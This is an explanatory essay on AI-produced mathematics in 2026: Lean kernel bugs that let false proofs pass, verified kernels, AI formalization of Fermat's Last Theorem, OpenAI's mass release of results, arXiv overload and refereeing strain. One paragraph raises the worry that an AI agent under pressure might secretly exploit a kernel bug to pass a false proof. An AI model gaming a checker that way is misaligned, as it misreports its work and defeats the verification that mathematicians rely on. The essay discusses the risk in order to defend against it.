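Everything so far relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

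Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used this bug to prove any statement, including the Collatz conjecture or its opposite. The Lean developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

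He traces the mistake to a step in which the kernel simplifies one kind of complicated definition. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, this step removed the parameter before the kernel had checked its type. Kumar's code put an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that expression, but an unrelated bug let it through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

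Afterward Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and de Moura says nanoda caught all of them. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) show that one of the mistakes could have affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, questions the value of independent checking in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean stores each proof as a complete term so that other programs can recheck it, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. He thinks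 the stored terms are also why Lean's kernel has to do so much, which leaves more room for bugs. Isabelle uses an older design with a smaller kernel, where only a few trusted functions can create theorems, so it doesn't need to store the proofs.

Paulson is right that stored proof terms take a lot of memory. Alpöge's exported proof takes up more than 61 gigabytes, and de Moura himself says the present method won't work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are now proposing. But Paulson wrote two days before de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the other bugs. Stored terms also made it much easier for people to recheck Alpöge's proof within a day using programs that shared no code with the official kernel.

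In September the security firm Trail of Bits found another way to make Lean accept an invalid proof, this time without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mistake in the function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text, and in Lean's logic it does. The compiled version returned the whole text instead. By combining the two results, the firm proved that an empty text was not empty, and from this contradiction it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

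The trick needed a command called `native_decide`, which tells Lean to run compiled code and accept the result. Any proof that uses this command relies on an extra axiom, so the trick shows up in the output of `#print axioms`. The bug affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, which Alpöge used. But his theorems rely only on the three standard axioms, so they can't depend on the bug.

The most thorough answer to such bugs is to prove that a kernel is correct. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO began working on this in the summer of 2026 (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Claude wrote the resulting kernel, con-leche, under his close supervision. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as set theory is consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

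Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turned it into a working program had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A false proof would have to get past two different compilers for both programs to accept it, explains de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. This assurance is slightly circular, since the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A bug in that kernel could hide a flaw in con-leche, but it would take an unlucky combination for the same flaw to let through a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

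Volunteers used all of these programs on Alpöge's proof. Sutherland's log shows that the official kernel had accepted all the compiled files by about 18:17 UTC on 20 November. Nanoda accepted the exported proof less than an hour later, after running for 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it that evening in just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron had given no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition the proof uses. A fourth kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Lean4lean and the official kernel ran on the compiled files, but nanoda and con-leche used an export that contained only the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with those two checks.

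The communities certified the proof before every check had finished. They listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that its runs on the full export still had no verdict on the morning of 22 November. The missing verdict matters little, because the official kernel had already checked the same proof file by file and several other kernels had accepted the export. Claude helped to write both the proof and con-leche, so the agreement of nanoda and lean4lean, which come from other developers, is also reassuring. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero, which seems fair.

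People worry that an AI agent under pressure to deliver a proof might secretly look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner says he hasn't yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Using several kernels is still a good precaution, because AI has become very good at finding such bugs.

### The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

Alpöge's proof was new mathematics, but most computer checking so far has dealt with theorems that people had already proved. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and produced roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using more than 13 million lines of Lean.

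Dozens of Claude agents did the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A first attempt failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others so that an agent can see what to prove next. The agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. People gave the agents short instructions about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon.

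The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Their argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but other people had already formalized a case that covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and both checks succeeded. He also had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he found nothing suspicious in the 100 or so lines.

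Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a proof of the same theorem, but he writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the formalization shows "essentially nothing" about the mathematics. He was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. He was excited by what the work showed about formalization. If AI can turn thousands of pages of existing research into Lean in 11 days, mathematicians will soon be able to have new papers formalized as they write them. He expects this to make refereeing much less painful. Formalization should also show which papers depend on results that are supposedly "known to the experts" but nobody has written down.

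Masullo's manuscript soon provided an example. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors may be repairable, but the group also showed a more serious flaw. The whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis it is supposed to prove. Proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis itself, so the draft as released is not a proof. This finding is far stronger evidence than the AI reports Vakil received on the first day, because anyone can run the Lean code that supports it.

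### What people still have to judge

If a proof is available in Lean, a referee no longer has to check it line by line. People still have to decide whether the theorem says what it should, but this is sometimes quick. In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written paper with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard recounts, in a post excerpted in skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, that he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version instead. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines of Lean. He scanned the file for anything that might damage his computer, compiled it, and read the statement, which used only Mathlib's definitions. In less than five minutes he knew that the counterexample was correct.

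It was so quick because other people had already checked the definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000 of them and, according to Hales, more than 700 contributors. If Mathlib doesn't yet cover a subject, somebody has to do that work first, as with the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups. Mathlib's reviewers are also short of time. According to The Next Web, the library had around 3,000 proposed changes open in September and did not accept reviews by AI.

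Mathematicians can test a new definition by proving simple facts about it before relying on it. Anyone who had tried to prove that 4 is not a `MyPrime` would have found it impossible, and so discovered the mistake in the Goldbach example. AI can write and run hundreds of these tests, but a person who knows the subject should choose at least some of them, because a model that got the definition wrong may make the same mistake in the tests.

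People also have to decide which tools to trust. Lean's developers can supply several kernels, but users have to run them, keep them up to date and look into any disagreement between them. The false Collatz proof passed nanoda's check only because the copy used was a week old.

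## Are there now more AI-generated proofs than mathematicians can check?

Nanoda checked Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean in 28 minutes, so computers can probably keep up with all the formal proofs that AI systems write. People are slower, and authors posted over 50 percent more mathematics papers in August 2026 than in January. Whether AI has produced more proofs than mathematicians can check therefore depends mostly on how many of those proofs come without a formal version.

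### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, while Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dent (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

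Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced something worth publishing on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and nearly all the rest were general arguments that a reader has to follow from beginning to end.

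By 10 October, 42 percent of the results, about 156 of the 372, had a complete Lean proof. The other 216 or so depended on prose. By another count, 290 of the results have Lean code. The two figures are compatible, because OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations and because some of the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this would be quick. One 199-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip where they could lie. Its formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so a specialist could probably check it in one short sitting.

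Readers soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. The 17 papers make up 2.4 percent of the release, but this counts only errors found within four days, and few people could have finished even one of the longer papers in that time.

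The papers also depend on one another. For example, one shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release. A referee has to check those as well or take them on trust.

These papers have no human author to answer a referee's questions. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. A reader who gets stuck on a step in one of the other papers must work it out alone or ask another AI.

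If each of the 722 papers took 15 hours to referee, the whole release would take about 10,800 hours, or six years of full-time work for one person. The published results took the model only about 1,100 hours of thinking. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000, so an equal share of the refereeing would take each of them less than an hour and a half. But a specialist in probability can't referee a paper on algebraic geometry, so the few experts in a narrow field might each have several weeks of extra reading while most of their colleagues have none.

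### How fast are submissions growing?

Unlike the one-time OpenAI release, preprints arrive every day. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two to double again. They rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

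Those totals cover every field on arXiv, including physics and computer science. For mathematics alone, *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports 4,040 papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, an increase of 56 percent. If September's figure was close to August's, mathematics made up about 16 percent of that month's submissions. Submissions may also vary by season, so a comparison with August 2025 would be better evidence of how much AI has added.

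According to *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. Submissions in algebraic geometry have grown less, but by late summer they seemed to be following the same trend. A plausible reason is that many combinatorics problems are easy to state and need little background theory, which would make them easier for a model to attempt.

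Craven thinks there could be more than twice as many mathematics papers in January 2027 as in January 2026. If the growth between January and August continued at the same rate, the number would be about 8,700, slightly more than double. But seven months is a short period to base a forecast on, and growth could slow once most mathematicians have adopted the tools.

By August, authors were posting about 2,270 more mathematics papers a month than in January, three times the size of the OpenAI release. These papers get far less publicity, but they probably matter more to referees because they keep coming and many of their authors will want to publish them in journals.

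Some of the growth may be good mathematics. Craven imagines a mathematician who chooses the strategy and writes every line of a proof, but uses a language model to search the literature, test a lemma on examples and speed up a program. She finishes in half the time. A referee would have no reason to complain about her paper, but now has two to review instead of one. Harlev doesn't know how much of the growth comes from careless AI-written papers and how much from faster research, and argues that in some ways it doesn't matter, since both kinds of paper need reviewing.

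It matters how many of the new papers include a formal proof. The arXiv totals don't separate these papers from the rest, but most of the extra papers are probably informal. Even OpenAI, with its enormous resources, had complete Lean proofs for fewer than half of its results when it released them. arXiv's complaints are also about prose papers. Gault (2026) quotes its description of "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles.

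Journal figures would be a more direct test, since not every preprint goes to a journal. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) cites the American Mathematical Society's 2025 report on waiting times. The median time from submission to acceptance was 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics*, 14.4 at *Analysis & PDE*, 16.4 at *Algebra & Number Theory* and 17.0 at the *Annals of Applied Probability*.

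These waits predate the surge of 2026, so they show only how slow refereeing already was. At that pace, a typical paper submitted in August 2026 would be accepted between August 2027 and January 2028, so acceptance times will be late to show any strain. The number of submissions and the share that journals reject without sending to a referee should change much sooner. Journals could help by publishing both figures every month.

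### What happens if papers double and referees do not?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that journals receive 1,000 papers a month and send each one to two referees, who each spend 15 hours on a report. Refereeing then takes 1,000 × 2 × 15 = 30,000 hours a month. If the number of papers doubles, it takes 60,000. If referees still have only 30,000 hours, either 1,000 papers a month get no referee, or each report gets seven and a half hours instead of 15.

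Most mathematics papers get one referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the review. The true totals are therefore smaller, but if the number of papers doubles and the refereeing hours don't increase, each paper still gets half as much time.

Formal proofs would help. Suppose a referee needs only 3 hours for a paper with a Lean proof, to read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether the result is worth publishing. If a fraction f of the 2,000 papers had such a proof, refereeing would take 60,000 − 48,000f hours. To fit within the 30,000 hours referees have, f would have to be 0.625, or five papers in every eight. If 42 percent of the papers had a formal proof, as in the OpenAI release, referees would still need almost 40,000 hours, a third more than they have.

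Editors could save time by rejecting more papers after a quick opinion, and they will probably do something like this. At half an hour each, opinions on 2,000 papers would take 1,000 hours. Editors could then reject half the papers and have the rest refereed as carefully as before. But quick opinions are about importance, so correct papers on minor questions would be the most likely to be rejected, and AI now makes these the easiest to write.

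Mathematicians could also spend less time refereeing. Goldman no longer intends to spend hours on tedious checking, particularly for journals that forbid referees to use language models, and trusts an AI audit more than a human one. If a fifth of the referees in the invented example stopped for the same reason, the others would have 24,000 hours for 4,000 reports, or six hours per report.

AI has probably produced more informal proofs than mathematicians can referee as carefully as before, at least in fields like combinatorics. Mathematicians were not checking every proof before AI either, but the growth in papers makes this gap worse and harder to ignore.

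### Who pays when papers are cheap to write?

Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, can now press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem. He thinks he could produce two useful papers in a day and read them carefully enough that any errors left would be quite subtle. Twenty such days would give him 40 papers to publish. At nine hours each, refereeing them would take 360 hours of unrewarded work, which is more than two people could do in a month full-time.

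Mathematicians have put up with this because most of them are also authors, and they referee other people's papers in return for having their own refereed. Craven argues that AI breaks this arrangement, because a language model produces papers but does not count as a referee. A person who posts 40 papers a year also can't referee 40 papers in return.

Editors want referees they trust, so they will avoid people known for mass-producing AI papers. This makes the problem worse by sending more requests to the remaining experts. Those who get too many will either accept more than they can do properly or refuse more often. An editor who doesn't know the field may look for people who have published in it, and choose someone who used a model to produce their papers and can't judge the proof.

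The volunteers who moderate arXiv are under strain too. They check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't referee papers. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result, he said in a statement that Gault quotes.

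Young mathematicians also risk losing credit for a result if they take time to make its proof clearer. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. After verifying the proof, Harlev and an adviser spent three weeks finding the clearest version of the argument, which saves time for future readers. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first.

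Harlev compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. Anyone competing for a job gains by solving many problems quickly and writing each one up only as well as necessary. Once some people do this, the others must follow or fall behind. This produces many papers that are hard to read, even though most authors would have preferred to write fewer and better ones.

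Paper mills, businesses that produce fake research and sell authorship of it to scientists, could add still more. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, cites an estimate that paper mills account for at least 2 percent of submissions across the sciences, and warns that AI could allow a mill to produce correct papers. One program would pick important questions, a second would try to answer them, and a third would formalize the answers to weed out mistakes. The mill would then sell each paper to someone who needed a publication.

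Dolores-Cuenca doesn't report that any such mill exists, but heard from some experts that one was plausible within a few years. That estimate now seems cautious. OpenAI published results on one in eleven of the problems its model tried, so if a failed attempt cost as much as a success, each result would have cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, far less than a researcher's annual salary. The model was still internal in October, but OpenAI said it was working to release it.

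Journals would find such a mill very hard to detect. Its papers would pass a formal check, and buyers could get past software that looks for AI-written text by rewriting the paper in their own words. A journal could ask the author to give a talk, but Dolores-Cuenca points out that honest authors sometimes speak badly because they are nervous, inexperienced or working in a second language. A long conversation with an expert would probably expose many buyers, but it would take up expert time, which journals are short of.

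### Limits and disclosure

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, in all fields. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv had already tightened its rules. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address had previously been enough. In May, according to Gault, it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

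Submissions rose by another 4 percent in the first month of the cap. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, so the rise doesn't show that the cap failed. But a cap per person is a weak limit on the total, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could reach October's figure. The cap makes more sense as a way to stop a few prolific authors from using up the moderators' time, which Dietterich described as the problem.

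The limit is also easy to avoid. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Paper mill customers would each submit their own purchase and stay well below the limit. OpenAI avoided arXiv altogether by using GitHub. At two papers a month, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts on arXiv.

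Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap. Someone who works with AI tools and automated experiments can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. Under the cap, the amount of science that enters the record each month depends on how much time volunteers have. Rejected submissions count toward the limit too, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Several prolific authors also told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output.

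The objection is strongest for someone who has three good papers in a month. But the cap delays that person by a few weeks, and without it other people's papers would wait in a longer queue. A fairer version might raise the limit for authors whose earlier papers had held up well, but this would favor established researchers over newcomers.

Harlev points out that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and the journal *TMLR* are also limiting authors, with new submission quotas. A quota forces authors to choose their best work, which may improve the papers referees see. But it also encourages people to add their names to each other's papers or divide a team's work among more submitters.

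Another approach is to require disclosure. Gault reports that arXiv lets authors use AI as a research tool if they disclose it and the paper is of scholarly interest. Disclosures vary a great deal. Goldman writes that AI helped with brainstorming and exploring the literature for a blog post, while Avasthi had Claude organize a set of complaints into a draft and then revised it. A referee for a mathematics paper would benefit from knowing, for example, that a model wrote the proof of Lemma 4 and that no author checked it.

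But a disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers or check any of them. It can also put honest authors at a disadvantage, if referees become suspicious of everyone who admits to using AI and those who hide it avoid suspicion. Editors could avoid some of this by asking all authors to say who checked each main step and how. That would be more useful than asking whether AI was involved, since a careless proof is just as wrong if a person wrote it.

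### Finding more people to check

AI reviewers can find errors before a referee starts reading, although someone has to deal with their false alarms. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, also wants to bring in more people. Trombetti, a professor in Naples, founded ProofForum, a public website where mathematicians can point out gaps in AI-generated proofs, repair them, simplify an argument or say that a result is already known. The site would record each person's contributions, so that someone who spent a week verifying a proof could get credit for it.

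A shared record would also prevent some duplicated work. If ten groups ask similar models to work on the same problem, several may find nearly the same argument without knowing it. A researcher could check ProofForum first to see what models have already tried and which attempts failed.

ProofForum's obvious weakness is that proofs posted there may go unread. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory, without checking every detail. He presents this as part of the experiment and hopes that someone who cares about one of the problems will read the proof. But he has done what worries referees, which is to produce papers with little effort and leave the checking to others. At least the checking is voluntary on ProofForum, where nobody asks a busy expert for a report by a deadline.

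Manuscripts on famous problems will attract volunteers, as Masullo's and Perelman's did, but a minor result in group theory is unlikely to attract any. ProofForum could therefore be useful for important results and for problems that a small group of specialists cares about, but it probably can't replace an editor who finds a reader for a paper nobody is eager to read.

Companies could pay for some of the checking. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results produced by AI. This adds capacity, and it seems fair that a company that releases 722 papers should help people read them. But the promise covers only major results, so it would do little for the thousands of ordinary papers on arXiv. Mathematicians may also hesitate to rely on a company's money to check its work. An independent body could address this concern by collecting contributions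 from several companies and choosing the reviewers itself.

### Do mathematicians still need journals?

Goldman, who works for the French research organization CNRS, would get rid of journals altogether. He goes through the five functions that the publishing analyst Michael Clarke says they serve. ArXiv already performs two of them, making results available and recording who had them first. Journals are also supposed to validate results, but Goldman says many referees skim the introduction and write a hasty report, often after months or years of delay. Mathematicians rarely use journals to decide what to read, since they hear about new work from arXiv, colleagues and seminars long before publication.

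The remaining function of journals is what Clarke calls designation, giving committees a quick measure of how good a researcher is. Goldman thinks this is now their main function and a poor reason to keep them. He also cites their cost. French public research spends around €78 million a year on journal subscriptions across all fields. He calculates that this would buy every researcher in the country a basic subscription to an AI model, with €20 million left over. He suggests keeping polished papers on arXiv and raw AI output on a separate site called Hexagon.

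Without journals, authors would no longer need a referee's report for every paper, so demand for refereeing would fall immediately. But without editors asking them to read unexciting papers carefully, referees would put in many fewer hours too. Goldman's description of hasty referees may also be too harsh, judging by the hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported.

Goldman admits other drawbacks. Journals still help a little with choosing what to read, and an acceptance is one of the few times mathematicians hear that they have done good work. He links the lack of such feedback to the poor mental health of many colleagues. He also says he has no idea how committees should evaluate people without journals. This is probably the most serious problem with his proposal, because committees might instead count preprints, which AI makes very easy to produce.

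Craven suggests a smaller change. People need journal publications to get jobs and promotions, but language models and the companies that build them do not, so he asks why their output should go to journals at all. Keeping AI papers out would free referees to review work that somebody's career depends on. The rule would be easy to apply to OpenAI's release, but much harder to apply to a person who had used AI for half of a proof or bought the whole paper.

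### Changing what earns credit

Limits and new websites leave authors with the same incentive to publish as much as possible, which Harlev wants to change. Harlev proposes that hiring committees revise their job advertisements in the current hiring season to name the activities they expect to remain valuable, and give those activities real weight. Journals and conferences would do the same with their reviewing guidelines. Harlev has strong opinions about what they should reward but leaves each organization to decide, because the situation is too urgent to wait for the whole profession to agree.

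If the change works, people will write fewer papers because they will gain little from writing more. A candidate might submit three papers instead of listing thirty, and discuss them with the committee for an hour. Committees would also have a reason to value three weeks spent making a proof clear.

The main risk is to people looking for jobs now. If one university rewards exposition and another still counts theorems, a graduate student has to prepare for both, and the safest choice is still to publish a lot. Harlev expects organizations to reach agreement as they try different rules, but that could take several hiring seasons. Good exposition is also harder to compare than a list of journals, and candidates can use a model to help write it. Committees would need to talk to candidates at length to find out what they understand, and many committees receive hundreds of applications.

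Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, responds to people who would call this moving the goalposts. He argues that the importance of a theorem was always a human judgment, but mathematicians could avoid making it explicitly as long as they could measure achievement by solving hard problems. In his analogy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold the day someone invented a way to make it. Proofs have similarly become easier to produce, so he thinks mathematicians should decide openly which questions are worth people's time.

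This is a convincing defense of changing the criteria, but it doesn't establish which criteria a committee should choose. Difficulty was a crude measure of importance, but an unknown student could impress people by solving a famous problem. If established mathematicians decide what is interesting, they may favor subjects and people they already know. Committees could limit this bias by publishing their criteria in advance and including members from outside the field.

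Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani are asking theoretical computer scientists how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should adapt now that AI can prove theorems better than people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson advertised their survey on 4 December, in the introduction to Braverman's essay. A conference can change its rules from one year to the next, and others may copy a prominent one like FOCS. But respondents may disagree about what the conference is for. Requiring a Lean proof with every submission, for instance, would save reviewers a lot of reading but make submitting harder in areas where Mathlib still lacks the basic definitions.

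## Is a correct proof enough if nobody understands it?

Gibbons writes that mathematicians expect an author, at a minimum, to understand the argument. Authors used to meet this expectation almost automatically, because hardly anyone could find a long proof without understanding most of it. Alpöge and Claude have now produced a correct proof that nobody can fully explain. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the theory behind its later stages.

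Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you can work it out again from the underlying idea. His example was a claim that 131 × 137 is four million. A calculator gives the right answer, 17,947, but Buzzard can reject the claim without one because the product of two odd numbers is never even.

Understanding also lets people adapt a proof. The sum of two odd numbers is even because each is one more than an even number, and the two extra 1s make 2. Someone who sees this can work out that if two numbers are each one more than a multiple of 3, their sum is two more than a multiple of 3. Knowing only that Lean verified the proof about odd numbers would give them no reason to expect this.

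Philosophers define mathematical understanding in several ways. One account mentioned in Boston Review defines it as reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and another as being able to carry out the reasoning. By early December several people could outline the plan of Alpöge's proof, but probably nobody could have carried out the reasoning unaided.

### What is a proof for?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust one another about results outside their own fields, but any of them could in principle check the proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede say this requires people to be able to grasp the proof's ideas and share them, and nobody can do either with millions of lines of unread code.

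The weak point of this argument is the phrase "in principle". If the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups counts as a proof because someone could in principle read all of its more than 10,000 journal pages, then Alpöge's proof meets the same standard, because someone could in principle follow every line of the Lean code. In practice, most mathematicians who cite the classification proof rely entirely on other people's word, whereas dozens of people reran the check of Alpöge's proof on their own machines and had to trust the software but not Alpöge.

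De Toffoli and Duede have a better case about ideas. A reader can learn a technique from one paper in the classification, but would probably learn very little from a random page of Alpöge's code. This is a good reason to want proofs that people can understand, but a weaker reason to say that anything else isn't a proof.

William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal, argued more directly in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He compared two periods of his career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Other mathematicians found his papers hard to absorb, and some advised students to avoid the subject, saying he was finishing it off. Mathematicians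 left the field within a few years, although many interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures and notes that explained how he thought, and the subject grew.

This is one man's recollection, and people may have left foliations for other reasons. But Thurston understood his own theorems, so he met Gibbons's minimum, and the field still emptied. If he was right about the cause, other people need to understand a proof, not just its author.

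Collas (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. A written proof is the residue of mathematical work, and people rebuild their shared understanding each time they return to it. AI makes written proofs very easy to produce, but Collas thinks machines play no part in rebuilding that understanding. That seems too strong, since AI systems have helped to write several guides to Alpöge's proof, though people still have to learn from them.

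Hilbert's definition of a formal proof doesn't require a reader. Nesterov compares such proofs to computer programs. Nobody can explain what insight a neural network uses to beat a chess grandmaster, but people still call it a chess program because it runs and wins. By that standard, Alpöge's code is a proof because Lean accepts it. But Nesterov says that mathematicians never really worked by Hilbert's definition, and doesn't know of anyone who has tried to submit an article written that way.

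The comparison with software works well for a theorem, which people can apply repeatedly without knowing how anyone proved it, but less well for the proof. A chess program stays useful because it can play new games, whereas a proof that nobody can learn from has little further use once everyone accepts the theorem.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that research should increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He is answering people who want to keep AI away from certain problems. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI, but who say that running the experiments themselves is what really matters.

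This is a strong argument against banning AI, but it gives less support to unreadable proofs. Juhász describes a checkable proof that people can read, so that they can study and generalize its techniques, whereas Alpöge's code could only be checked. A cure that nobody understands would also change more for a patient than certainty about the Riemann hypothesis does for number theorists, who had already been assuming it in their papers for decades.

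Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, thinks mathematicians are deceiving themselves when they say they value understanding most. They may be applauded for explaining a proof, but being the first to finish one can get them a job. Grant proposals promise new results, and hardly ever better explanations of old ones. An eminent colleague told Zibrowius about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, because anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer. Zibrowius concludes that AI companies have taken the existing culture of mathematics to its extreme, and that the culture's priorities may have been wrong.

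The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits what happened to Masullo. It only shows what mathematicians reward, though, which may differ from what they should want from a proof. They also haven't rewarded priority alone. Mochizuki would have been the first to prove the abc conjecture, but most specialists refuse him the credit because they can't follow a crucial step. Before formal checking, other people had to understand a proof before its author could get credit for being first, so mathematicians rarely had to choose between rewarding priority and rewarding understanding. Formal checking removes that requirement, so they now have to choose.

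### The four-color theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They listed almost 2,000 arrangements of neighboring regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. For each arrangement, the computer showed that an even smaller map would also need five colors, which is a contradiction. The calculations took more than a thousand hours.

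Many mathematicians were unhappy with the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no person could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. The resistance gradually faded. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas produced a simpler version with 633 arrangements to check, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, including the parts that had needed a computer.

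Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. Later versions of the proof gave them more certainty, but still no explanation that a person could grasp as a whole.

Mathematicians did learn something from the proof. To show that every smallest map contained an arrangement from the list, Appel and Haken used a technique called discharging, which is now a standard tool in the study of networks. People had developed this part and could explain it. They learned much less from the computer's long case check, although the theorem depended on it just as much.

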